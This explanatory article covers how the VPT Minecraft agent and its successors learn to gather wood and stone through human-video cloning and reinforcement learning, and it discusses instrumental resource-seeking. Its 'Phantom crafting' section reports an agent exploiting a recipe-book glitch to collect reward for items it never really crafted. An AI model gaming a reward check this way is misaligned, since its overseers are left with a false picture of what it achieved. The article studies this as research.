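# Instruction-following Minecraft agents built on human gameplay video: VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT

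## Wood, stone and what shared gathering would mean

VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT are neural networks that learned to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard by copying recordings of people. VPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, only plays, while the later STEVE-1 and GROOT also follow instructions given as text or a short video clip. Human players begin almost any Minecraft project by collecting wood and then stone, so a network that copies them may well do the same under very different instructions. It is an open question whether these agents use the same gathering behavior for many instructions. If they do, the behavior could come from the human recordings, from the rewards that some agents received in training, or from the rules of the game.

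### Survival mode and the crafting order

Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated landscape of cubic blocks, such as dirt, sand, stone and tree trunks. Players break blocks, collect them and place them elsewhere. In survival mode, which these agents play, a player starts with nothing and has to gather or craft every item while dealing with hunger and with monsters that come out at night. The game sets no single objective, but its crafting recipes give it structure. In *MineRL*, a dataset of more than 500 hours of human play, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items, many of which a player can get only by first getting others.

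The usual route from nothing to a diamond runs like this:

1. Log. The player walks up to a tree and hits the trunk bare-handed, holding the mouse button for about three seconds until a block comes loose.
2. Planks. One log makes four planks, in a small crafting grid on the inventory screen.
3. Sticks. Two planks make four sticks.
4. Crafting table. Four planks make a table, which the player sets on the ground. It opens a larger grid, and tools need the larger grid.
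5. Wooden pickaxe. Three planks and two sticks.
6. Cobblestone. The pickaxe breaks stone into cobblestone. Bare hands will also break stone, slowly, but leave nothing to pick up.
7. Stone pickaxe. Three cobblestones and two sticks.
8. Furnace. Eight cobblestones.
9. Iron. The stone pickaxe brings out iron ore, the furnace (with some fuel) melts the ore into ingots, and three ingots with two sticks make an iron pickaxe.
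10. Diamond. It lies deep underground and needs an iron pickaxe.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports how quickly experienced players made key items. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, while a diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes. Players therefore spend the opening minutes on wood and stone, and the rest of the game builds on them.

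Every pickaxe requires wood. The Minecraft Wiki gives a single crafting pattern for pickaxes, two sticks plus three units of some material, and sticks are made from planks. Guss and colleagues call wood a prerequisite for all tools. Wooden tools do not require stone, but iron requires both a stone pickaxe and a furnace, so nearly everything from iron upward depends on cobblestone. Baker and colleagues calculated that a diamond pickaxe, plus some torches for light, takes five logs and eleven cobblestones. Goals that have little to do with tools can also require both materials, such as cooking meat in a furnace, which is made from cobblestone mined with a pickaxe. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) reports that wood, stone, crafting tables and furnaces all appear in recordings of people pursuing a diamond, an iron pickaxe or cooked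 meat.

This order applies to almost every tool, but there are ways around it. Breaking leaves sometimes yields a stick, with no log needed. Villagers sell stone pickaxes, and about two in five toolsmiths' chests in villages contain an iron one, according to the Minecraft Wiki. Players can also dig dirt, sand and gravel with bare hands, so they can build in dirt without gathering any wood.

### How an agent learns to play

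An agent's policy is the network that uses what is on the screen to decide the next action, meaning which keys to press and how to move the mouse. It gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws from those probabilities. The policies here do this 20 times a second.

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the action that a recorded player took. If the player had seen frames o₁ to oₜ and then took action aₜ, training adjusts the network π so as to shrink the penalty

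−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

summed over all the moments in the recordings. The penalty is zero when the network was certain of the right action and grows without limit as the probability it gave that action approaches zero. No reward enters into this, and the network does not have to play the game while it learns. Nor does the formula contain anything about why the player acted. If people standing in a forest at the start of a game mostly chop, the network learns to chop when it sees a forest at the start of a game. The habits that a policy picks up this way, before anyone applies an instruction or a reward, are its human data prior.

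In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by playing. It receives a number, the reward, when something good happens, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In one *MineRL* task, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and gets one point for each unit of wood, up to 64. The difficulty is that the agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from it. Baker and colleagues point out that a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for an agent already facing the tree. A policy that pressed the attack button with probability 1/2 at each step would manage that with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. This makes it appealing to clone human play first and then train with rewards, a step called reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

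A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input, so the same network can do different things in the same place. The goal might be a task number, a sentence or a video clip. The network may not learn to use it, though. Suppose the training data show people in fresh worlds, some planning to build a house and others to look for diamonds. For the first minute they all chop wood. During that minute, the screen alone predicts the next action nearly as well as the screen and the goal together, so training barely penalizes a policy that ignores the goal.

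### Instrumental subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, including one toward acquiring resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some things are worth having for a wide range of final goals and situations, because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Wood in Minecraft seems a clear example, since a player who wants a diamond, a cooked chicken or a cabin is better off with ten logs than with none. The general thesis is open to dispute. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test it for agents with randomly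 selected desires, and found a bias toward preserving one's desires, as Bostrom expected, and another toward choices that leave less to chance. Minecraft is an easier case because its recipes show what leads to what. But Bostrom was writing about agents that reason from ends to means, and expected the pattern to show more reliably in more intelligent agents. A network trained to imitate human players may chop trees only because they did, without sharing their reasons.

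### Three things "shared" could mean

Suppose an agent told to "build a tower" is carrying a dozen logs ten minutes later, and that it also collects logs when told to find a diamond. Saying that the two instructions share a gathering behavior could mean three different things.

Shared gathering could mean that the agent reuses a skill, making the same movements under several instructions. Whether it is told to build a tower or collect wood, the agent gets blocks by walking up to something, aiming the crosshair at it and holding down the attack button. We can infer little from this reuse about how much the agent collects, because it might chop with identical movements under both instructions but collect fifty logs under one and three under the other.

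Default gathering is gathering that the agent does whatever the instruction, or with none. If an agent told to build a tower is gathering by default, it chops trees because it is in a forest and usually chops trees there. It would chop about as much if told to swim, and it may never use the logs in a tower.

Prerequisite gathering is gathering the agent does because the instructed result needs the material. A tower needs blocks, and a player in survival mode starts without any. The easiest tower is a pillar, built by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. Dirt will do for that, so logs are a prerequisite only if the tower is to be wooden, or if it is to be stone and the agent still lacks a pickaxe. If the agent collects many logs but builds a dirt pillar, the logs would be hard to explain as preparation.

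The line between a default and a prerequisite can blur, even in human play. Baker and colleagues paid players to build a basic house within ten minutes out of dirt, wood and sand, none of which requires a tool. Many of the players still spent about the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone for better tools before gathering building blocks. They could have built the house without the stone, but better tools speed up the work, so the detour may have been sensible, or it may just be what these players always do. Bostrom's definition would cover the stone, since it includes anything that improves the odds of success. Here, a material counts as a prerequisite only if the result is out of reach without it, a stricter definition that one can check against the recipes.

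All three can be true of the same agent, and a log count under a single instruction cannot separate them. Comparing log counts across instructions, and with no instruction, can at least show how much of the gathering happens by default.

### Where the gathering could come from

The human recordings are an obvious place the gathering habit may come from, since people chop trees early and often, and cloning penalizes any departure from what they did. Whoever collects the recordings also influences the habit. Guss and colleagues paid players game currency in proportion to their score on set tasks, but paid only for time played in open-ended survival, to avoid imposing a goal.

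Training with reward could also teach an agent to gather, either directly, as in the task that gives points for wood, or indirectly, by rewarding an item that requires wood to make.

The rules of the game alone might explain shared gathering. Crafting a pickaxe requires wood, so an agent that crafts one will gather wood however it learned to play, even if neither people nor reward favored gathering itself.

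These accounts predict different things when someone removes an ingredient.

| If gathering comes from… | Remove the reward | Remove the human data | Hand the agent the materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | It stays | It disappears or changes character | It continues, at least where recorded players would have continued |
| Reward | It disappears, or falls back to its earlier level | It stays, provided the agent can find the reward at all | It continues if reward pays per log, and stops if reward pays only for the finished item |
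| Rules of the game | It stays while the agent still makes things that need wood or stone | It stays, on the same condition | It stops |

These tests are all somewhat less clean than they appear in the table. Removing the reward is the simplest, since one can compare a cloned policy before and after reinforcement learning. If the agent already gathered before that training, the reward did not create the habit, though it may have strengthened it.

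Removing the human data would give a result that is harder to interpret, because chopping a log takes 60 attack actions. An agent trained without recordings may collect no wood only because it never holds the button down long enough. That failure would be good evidence that the original agent learned how to chop from people. It would not show whether the agent also learned from them to chop when the instruction calls for something else, which is what default gathering means.

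Giving the agent the materials has its own problem, because a cloned policy sees the row of carried items at the bottom of the screen, just as the player did. In the recordings, players with a full row of blocks may well have moved on to building, and the clone would then stop chopping by imitation, without understanding what the blocks are for. An agent that stops could therefore be responding to the game's rules or copying the recordings. It is more informative if the agent keeps chopping with a full row, because the rules no longer give it a reason to.

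The game's rules overlap with the other two explanations, since they affect an agent largely through them. People gather wood first because the recipes require it, and for the same reason a reward for iron pickaxes is in effect also a reward for logs. The rules alone can explain gathering only where the instructed result needs the material. Some of the most useful instructions are therefore those that need no wood or stone, such as digging dirt or swimming, because an agent that cuts down trees while following them must be doing so for some other reason.

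## VPT in 2022: copying human players from video

Behavioral cloning requires a record of which keys the player pressed, which online videos lack. VPT, short for Video PreTraining, fills in the missing keypresses. Baker and colleagues first paid people to play Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse. They used those logs to train a network to infer actions from video, then ran it over about 70,000 hours of web video. Finally, they trained a policy to imitate the players in those videos, using the inferred actions. They call this policy the VPT foundation model. It takes no instructions and was trained without rewards, so it shows what an agent can learn from imitation alone.

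### From pictures to keypresses

Baker and colleagues hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork at $20 an hour, and at first asked them only to play survival mode as they normally would. They later asked that at least half of the uploads come from the first 30 minutes of a new world, and that contractors spend some sessions mostly chopping trees. Ordinary play and tree chopping together came to 1,962 hours.

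Those hours served to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a network that looks at a stretch of video and works out which keys and mouse movements produced it. It takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicts the action at every frame. Its training penalty is

−log p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T),

where o₁ to o_T are all the frames of the clip. The penalty for a policy has the same form but stops at oₜ, because an agent in the middle of a game cannot look at frames that do not exist yet. Near the ends of a clip the IDM sees little on one side, so Baker and colleagues moved the window along 64 frames at a time and kept only the predictions for the middle 64.

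Later frames make a player's action much easier to identify. When a player presses E, the IDM's input includes the frames where the inventory opens. A policy has only the frames before the keypress, so it has to predict whether the player is about to craft something, keep chopping or wander off. Baker and colleagues found the IDM about 100 times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings.

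They had expected this because a game's mechanics are far simpler than the range of things people do in it. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, used small mazes and grids to work out why. If a player's position shifts one square to the right, the action was "right" whatever the maze looks like, but the player's policy has to encode the whole route to the exit. People are also less predictable than game mechanics. On an open grid with the target in the opposite corner, going right and going down are equally good, so a player might do either, but the next frame shows which one they did. When Morin and colleagues made the player's choices more random and kept the data scarce, ordinary clones did worse, while clones trained on an IDM's labels did almost as well as before.

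The experiment with changing goals is the most relevant to VPT. An IDM reached perfect accuracy without being given the player's goal, but a clone without the goal could not, even after training on every possible move. The VPT foundation model likewise has no input for the player's goal, such as building a house or finding a diamond. Apart from any clues on the screen, it can only learn how often players take an action such as chopping in a given situation, averaged over their goals.

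On contractor recordings Baker and colleagues kept out of training, the best IDM got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement (an R² of 0.97). In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn that overall figures like these can mask failures on rare actions. In Minecraft, such failures would probably do little harm to chopping, where the attack button stays down for seconds at a time, but more to crafting, which depends on a few well-placed clicks.

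Crafting depended on good labels. Baker and colleagues trained several IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor data, used each to label the same videos, and cloned a new policy from each set of labels. Policies crafted something only if their IDM had trained on at least 10 hours of data, and they made crafting tables only if it had trained on at least 50. Beyond 100 hours, there was little or no further gain. The foundation model's IDM trained on nearly 20 times that much, so poor labels probably don't limit the foundation model's crafting, unless the web videos looked too different from the contractors' recordings. The labeling method has since spread beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) describes a single IDM, trained on recordings from many settings, that can infer actions in games that were not in its training data.

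### Choosing the videos

Baker and colleagues gathered their web videos by keyword search. More than half of the 29 search terms were for beginners' guides, first episodes or new worlds, such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "ultimate minecraft starter guide", "minecraft survival fresh start" and "episode 1" in several languages. They then used a list of banned words to filter out videos of console and phone versions, multiplayer games, timelapses and some popular variants of the game. This left about 270,000 hours.

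The next filter used the video images. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted 8,800 sample frames into clean survival play, survival play with something pasted over it (such as a channel logo or the player's face), and everything else. They could recognize survival mode by the rows of hearts and chicken drumsticks at the bottom of the screen, which show health and hunger. A classifier trained on their answers then checked three frames per second of video, and Baker and colleagues kept the clean stretches that lasted at least five seconds, which came to about 70,000 hours.

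VPT selected videos to match the game in which the agent would be tested, not to show tree chopping, but its choices still favored footage of gathering. The filter removed creative mode, in which players have unlimited blocks and can build without collecting anything. Videos for beginners and first episodes also tend to show the start of a game, when players need wood most. Web videos about elaborate castles would also have shown human play, but they would presumably have taught a clone to chop much less.

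By contrast, the tree-chopping sessions that Baker and colleagues requested from contractors were used to train the IDM, which only labels the actions in a video, so they did not directly bias the foundation model toward collecting wood. If a player in a web video is swimming, a good IDM will label the action as swimming, however many hours of chopping it trained on.

### Cloning the players

The cloning was then standard, except that the action aₜ in the penalty was one the IDM had inferred instead of a recorded keypress. The policy has half a billion parameters and trained on the 70,000 hours of video 30 times, which took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

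To copy people more faithfully, VPT's policy chooses among 8,461 whole combinations of buttons, with a separate choice of where to move the mouse. Suppose that in some situation half of all players walk forward while attacking, and the other half step left while dropping an item. A network that decided on each key independently would give each of these keys a probability of one half, so it might walk forward while dropping an item, which none of the players did.

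Baker and colleagues' other choice was to delete idle frames from the training data. Players press no key and leave the mouse still in 35% of frames, but early clones often idled more than 95% of the time. In tests, deleting idle frames generally helped and raised all the crafting rates. The policy therefore copies people with most of their pauses removed, so its counts per hour do not purely reflect human habits.

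### Play with no instruction and no reward

Baker and colleagues tested the foundation model in 2,500 survival-mode games of 60 minutes each. It chops down trees, collects the logs, turns some into planks, and sometimes makes a crafting table. It also makes some sticks, but no wooden tools. Without a pickaxe it has no regular way to get cobblestone, so it mostly gathers wood and digs some dirt, sand and gravel.

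The model seems to do a bit of everything human players do. It often chops trees, but it also collects flowers and makes dye from them, hunts animals, eats berries and mushrooms, kills zombies at night and takes items from village chests. It swims, and it climbs by building pillars under itself, which OpenAI describes in its announcement of VPT as common among players.

The foundation model is much worse at crafting than the people it copies. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44 per hour. The contractors' rate may be higher than in ordinary play, because Baker and colleagues had asked them to start new worlds often, and players need a new table in each world. But the difference, a factor of nearly 29, is too large for that alone to explain.

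Some of the shortfall may come from visual differences between the web videos and the test game. Without further training, a version of the policy with 71 million parameters, about a seventh of the size, played better than the large one and even made a few wooden tools. Baker and colleagues suspect that the large network was fitted too closely to visual peculiarities of web video that the test game lacks. After extra training on recordings from the same game engine as the test, the large model did best. It had therefore probably learned more about crafting from the web videos than its rate of 0.19 crafting tables an hour would indicate.

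### How much human play it takes

Baker and colleagues trained a series of policies on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play to see how these behaviors depend on the amount of data. Policies trained on more data collected more logs, dug more and crafted more. Only those trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables.

The policies also differ in their data source and, in one case, their size. Those with up to 1,000 hours learned from the contractors' recordings, with the true keypresses, while those with 5,000 or more learned from web video with the IDM's labels. All had 71 million parameters except the last, which is the foundation model itself. If anything, the change of source probably makes the effect of more data look smaller, since the contractors' recordings had exact labels, came from the test game's own engine and included the tree-chopping sessions. The policies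 trained on them still made no crafting tables. A clone therefore seems to need a lot of human play before it goes on from wood to crafting, though the exact threshold might change with a different model or mix of videos.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets further with much less play by splitting the job between two networks. Its system, Mirror, uses a large general video model adapted on 2,946 hours of the VPT recordings, without the keypresses. This model generates a picture of what a good player would see next, and a second network picks the actions to get there. The second network starts untrained and learns from its own attempts, with no recorded human actions and no reward. After about 140 hours of practice, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of hour-long episodes and an iron one in 15.6%.

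Mirror helps to separate knowing how to chop from knowing when to. In another test, Ryu and colleagues compared two versions of the second network on chopping down a tree. The version that had learned only from random movement never succeeded, while the version that had practiced following the video model's pictures succeeded every time. So an agent can learn the movements of chopping without anyone's keypresses, provided that human video shows it what to aim for. The results are less informative about when to chop, because in the pickaxe runs a hand-written rule set the video model's next item, beginning with wood. The foundation model chopped trees without such a rule.

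### Narrower recordings

If the model's habit of gathering wood comes from the recordings, training it on different recordings should change that habit. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation model separately on two narrower sets of recordings, again using behavioral cloning without reward, to produce two new policies.

VPT built the early-game set from the 70,000 hours of video by selecting videos whose descriptions included phrases like "episode 1", "new world" or "from scratch". It kept only the first five minutes of each, about 3,000 hours in total. For the house-building set, contractors played about 420 hours in new worlds, each time building a simple house in around ten minutes. The table gives the results as multiples of the foundation model's results.

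| Policy | Logs | Planks | Crafting tables | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.19 per hour) | None |
| Early-game clone | 4.3 times | 6.1 times | 2.5 times | None |
| House-building clone | 7 times | 59 times | 213 times | Wooden and stone |

The early-game clone gives the cleaner comparison. Its videos are a subset of those used to train the foundation model, with labels from the same IDM, so the second round of training added no new footage. It only gave more weight to the opening minutes, which had made up about 4% of the total, yet log collection more than quadrupled. Extra training of any kind might have had some effect, but it would not obviously increase log collection in particular. No new behaviors appeared, as would be expected if the second round only made existing behaviors more frequent.

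*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the VPT researchers' hypothesis that this clone had a stronger prior for gathering resources and making tools than the foundation model did, which would explain why the two policies later responded differently to reward. The log counts support the claim about gathering, but the claim about tools has less support, since the clone made none before it was trained with reward. The clone also learned to explore from the recordings of the opening minutes. In *GROOT* (2023), the paper that introduced the agent of that name, it did better on exploration tasks than a version later trained with reward, which the paper attributes to the exploratory nature of the recordings.

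The house-building clone changed much more. It made wooden tools, mined cobblestone with a wooden pickaxe and then made stone tools. This was the first time VPT gathered stone regularly. Baker and colleagues had asked the contractors to avoid stone but allowed stone tools. Many contractors made these tools at the start, although the house did not require them, and the clone learned to do the same.

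The players' habits don't account for the whole 213-fold increase. The house recordings came with true keypresses instead of the IDM's predictions. They also came from the same game engine as the test, which Baker and colleagues say probably helped the large model recover skills it already had. The 420 hours of house building were not enough by themselves. A policy trained on them from scratch did far worse than one that started from the foundation model, and stone tools appeared only when the foundation model had been trained on the full 70,000 hours. The model seems to have learned much of its ability from the web videos, and fine-tuning on the house recordings made it use that ability more often.

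The size of the increase is also odd. If it applies to the rate of 0.19, the house-building clone made about 40 crafting tables an hour, roughly seven times as many as the contractors. A player who remembers where a table is can reuse it instead of making another. The house recordings all start in a new world and end within 20 minutes, while the test games lasted an hour, so the clone may have kept repeating the opening.

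The house-building clone made 59 times as many planks as the foundation model from 7 times as many logs, or about eight times as many planks per log. The clone can't have turned more than all of its logs into planks, so the foundation model turned at most about one in eight of its own into planks. It may have placed some of the others as blocks, but it crafted nothing from most of the logs it chopped. That looks much more like default gathering than preparation.

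The house-building clone mostly failed to build houses, though OpenAI reports that it sometimes put up a rudimentary shelter. It learned the players' way of collecting materials far more reliably than it learned to build with them. For a later round of recordings, Baker and colleagues gave contractors the materials at the start and asked them to spend most of their time placing blocks, because placing "seems to be harder to learn".

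## VPT with reward: what reinforcement learning added

VPT's cloned policies chop down trees without having been rewarded for it. Baker and colleagues then trained some of them with rewards, aiming for an agent that could craft a diamond pickaxe. They tried several starting points, and in one run they omitted the usual safeguard against forgetting what the policy had learned from people. The runs therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of what the reward and the human recordings each contributed to gathering.

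### The task and its rewards

Every episode began in a new survival world with an empty inventory and lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 actions. That is less than half the time experienced players usually need for a diamond pickaxe. If the agent died, it lost its items and reappeared near its starting point, but the time limit did not reset. Baker and colleagues ran about 1.4 million episodes over six days, on 80 GPUs and nearly 57,000 CPUs. That comes to roughly 233,000 hours of play, more than three times the 70,000 hours of video used to train the foundation model. To reduce computation, they used a version of the policy with 248 million parameters, about half the usual number.

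A reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would have come too rarely to learn from, so VPT rewarded every item on the way to it.

| Item | Points each | Number rewarded | Most it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
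| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 | 2 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | No limit | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | No limit | No limit |

An agent can earn up to one point for each of the wood and stone items, from logs to the furnace, for a total of 8. Coal and torches are worth at most 4 more points and the iron items at most 12, so an agent can earn 24 points before it finds a diamond. A diamond pickaxe and the three diamonds needed to make it are worth another 16.

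Baker and colleagues set the quantities by working backward through the recipes from the diamond pickaxe, then adding items useful to a player, such as torches and spare logs. They divided the points for bulk items by the quantity. Otherwise the agent might have kept making planks, which it can use by the dozen, and neglected to make the one crafting table it needs.

Logs account for one of the 24 points, but the agent can quickly earn more by crafting with them. It earns 1/8 of a point for picking up a log and another 1/5 for turning it into four planks. Making those planks into a crafting table adds a full point, for a total of 1.325.

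Later rewards also depended on wood, but they had less influence on how the agent started an episode, because training discounted each reward by a factor of 0.999 for every action before it. At the start of an episode, the reward for a crafting table 970 actions away, the median for experienced players, counted for 38% of its full value. Rewards for stone tools 2,790 actions away counted for 6%, and for a diamond 10,000 actions away, less than 0.01%. The incentive to head for a tree at the start therefore came mostly from the rewards for logs and the simple wooden items the agent could make from them. Training the agent to make some other tool, with the same early rewards, would probably have encouraged it to head for a tree about as much.

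### Why reward alone never finds a log

In one run, Baker and colleagues started from a policy with random weights, as is standard in reinforcement learning, and it earned almost no reward. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a random policy's chance of getting one on any given attempt is only (1/2)⁶⁰. Training lasted 16.8 billion actions. Even if every one had started a fresh attempt in front of a tree, the chance of getting even one log would have been about one in 70 million.

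An agent that starts out acting randomly can still improve if it finds an easier reward first. This agent occasionally broke leaves and got a stick, which earned 1/16 of a point. In principle, it could have learned from this to attack things near trees, and so come to collect logs. But it never learned to collect logs reliably, even with an entropy bonus, a common addition to the training objective that encourages exploration by favoring varied actions.

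OpenAI argues in its announcement that imitating people is likely to be a much more helpful way to explore than acting at random. Without rewards, the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, or about one in every 32 ten-minute episodes. At that rate, it would have made about 44,000 in 1.4 million episodes without learning anything further. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from the larger version of the policy, but it shows how often an agent that copies people would come across rewards that a random one would practically never reach.

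The failure of the random policy shows that the agent needed human data to discover chopping under these conditions. Once it knew how to chop, it might well have learned from the rewards alone to chop at the start of every episode.

### Protecting what the policy learned from people

Reinforcement learning can also erase skills that a policy already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The foundation model does not smelt iron before reinforcement learning, but it trained on videos of people using furnaces, so it may have some ability to smelt once it has a furnace and ore. Early in reinforcement learning it has neither, so it earns no reward for smelting, and updates that improve its chopping and crafting can overwrite any such ability.

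To reduce it, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the one it started as:

L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ), where KL(π_pt, π_θ) = Σₐ π_pt(a) log[π_pt(a) / π_θ(a)].

Here π_θ is the policy in training, π_pt is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, the sum runs over the possible actions a, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. It becomes large when π_θ almost never takes an action that π_pt often takes.

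Suppose the old policy, facing a tree, attacks half the time and walks away half the time. If the new policy attacks 90% of the time, the KL term is 0.51, using natural logarithms. If it attacks 99.9% of the time, the term is 2.76. Training will therefore almost eliminate walking away only if this raises the reward enough to outweigh the larger KL term.

Baker and colleagues found that a high ρ kept the agent from properly learning to earn the reward, while a low ρ failed to protect its skills. They therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, which brought it to about 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. In the tree example, the weighted penalty for attacking 99.9% of the time would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.07. The human data prior constrained the agent strongly early on, when it still had most of the items to discover, and much less by the end.

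The KL penalty also replaced the entropy bonus. When the agent has no evidence that one action is better than another, an entropy bonus pushes it toward random actions, whereas the KL penalty pushes it toward what a person would probably do. This helps when the rewards are misleading. For example, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, leaving the crafting table on the surface. But the agent needs a table again for the stone pickaxe, so it is better to spend a few seconds picking it up first. As Dharna and colleagues point out, human players generally plan for such later needs, and a policy that copies them may do so before it has learned to from rewards.

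DECKARD, a later system, trains versions of VPT's house-building clone to collect particular items, changing only some small added layers and the part that estimates future reward. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) reports that the KL penalty was still important, even though keeping most of the policy's weights fixed might be expected to prevent forgetting. The penalty's weight again decayed during training.

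### Four runs

Baker and colleagues compared four runs. One started from random weights, and the others from the foundation model or the early-game clone, which is the foundation model after extra imitation training on the opening minutes of play.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Score | What it learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Everything up to furnaces and iron ore, but no iron ingots |
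| Early-game clone | Yes | About 25 | Every item, including some diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game clone | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The score of 25 is above the 24 points available before diamonds, so some of it must have come from diamonds. By the end of training, this agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For human players with the same goal, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was at least as reliable as people up to the first diamond, but much less reliable at the last step, which required finding three diamonds and crafting the pickaxe before time ran out.

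Before this training, the early-game clone had made crafting tables but no tools. Training with the reward taught it to make diamond pickaxes, and it mined stone regularly for the first time. The house-building clone had learned to mine stone from human recordings alone, so reward was not the only way to teach that skill.

The run without the KL penalty used the same rewards but never reached stone. It learned to obtain only the four items that the early-game clone already could, and its progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues think it lost the skills for later items, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, while practicing the early ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because this run used a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the network smaller, but the lower rate helped it. Baker and colleagues chose the best of five rates for this run, and at the rate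 used in the other runs the agent did not even learn to collect logs.

That last result is surprising because the early-game clone was already collecting plenty of logs before it received any reward. Without the KL penalty, large updates evidently destroyed this behavior even though the agent was rewarded for it.

The difference between the scores of 13 and 25 also suggests that the recordings helped. Both runs used the same rewards and penalty formula, but the one with an extra round of imitation scored nearly twice as high. Baker and colleagues did each run only once, so luck could explain part of the gap, although it seems too large to be luck alone.

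A clone's performance before reinforcement learning may be a poor guide to what it can learn with reward. In a preliminary comparison with somewhat different settings, the house-building clone, which already made wooden and stone tools, was ahead at first. After 800,000 episodes, the early-game clone overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. Training on the house recordings, in which players had no need for iron, may have weakened what the foundation model had learned about furnaces, but the comparison cannot confirm this.

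### Phantom crafting

Baker and colleagues suspected that the agent trained from the foundation model failed to make iron ingots because it was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had the materials. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues gave a different explanation for why this starting point did badly. The explanation came from the VPT researchers, one of whom, Jeff Clune, worked on both papers.

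According to this account, the agent had found a glitch in the game. Minecraft's inventory screen has a recipe book, and when a player clicks on an item there, the game moves the ingredients into the crafting grid. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the grid filled, the item appeared in its inventory without being crafted. The agent could not use this item, and the game did not count it as crafted. But the reward function checked only whether the agent had obtained the item, so it gave the points anyway.

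The agent used the glitch to earn the easy point for a crafting table. A phantom table does not open the larger crafting grid that tools require, so the agent could not make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one, and it missed the larger rewards for those items.

Minecraft has at least one known bug of this kind. A confirmed report on Mojang's bug tracker, *In the survival inventory, when putting something into the crafting field*, describes how a player can create a "ghost item" by completing a recipe and closing the inventory in the same frame. VPT's agent probably used a different trick, since it cannot press the inventory key and click in the same frame, but both tricks seem to depend on closing the screen before the game has finished updating it.

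The early-game clone did not fall into this trap. Dharna and colleagues report that the VPT researchers attribute this to its stronger prior for gathering and toolmaking, which made it more likely to craft properly from the start. Once an agent often uses real tables to make pickaxes and mine ore, a phantom table loses it more reward than it gains, so training steers it away from the glitch. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, which could be tested by training the foundation model again with the glitch fixed.

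The 2026 account also conflicts with the published results. It describes an agent that failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, but the 2022 paper reports that the agent trained from the foundation model got as far as furnaces and iron ore, which require a working pickaxe. An agent that could make only phantom tables could earn about 4 points, from logs, planks, sticks and the table, while the published run reached about 13. The researchers may have been recalling an earlier run, or the glitch may have slowed the published one without stopping it. Phantom crafting probably did happen, but it is doubtful that it explains the whole gap between 13 and 25.

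Rewarding a crafting table normally also rewards collecting wood, because the recipe uses up four planks. A phantom table created by the glitch uses none, so the reward no longer encourages the agent to replace the wood it has spent.

### Trees first, wherever the agent starts

Besides learning more recipes, the agent that reached 25 points learned broader skills. Baker and colleagues saw it explore caves, mine in efficient patterns, return to crafting tables it had placed earlier and burn old wooden pickaxes as fuel. It also seems to have gathered roughly as much wood as the recipes required. The reward covered eight logs, but the recipes for all the rewarded items require only five, and the agent rarely collected the other three. Those would have earned 3/8 of a point, but going on to the next tool was presumably a better use of a ten-minute episode.

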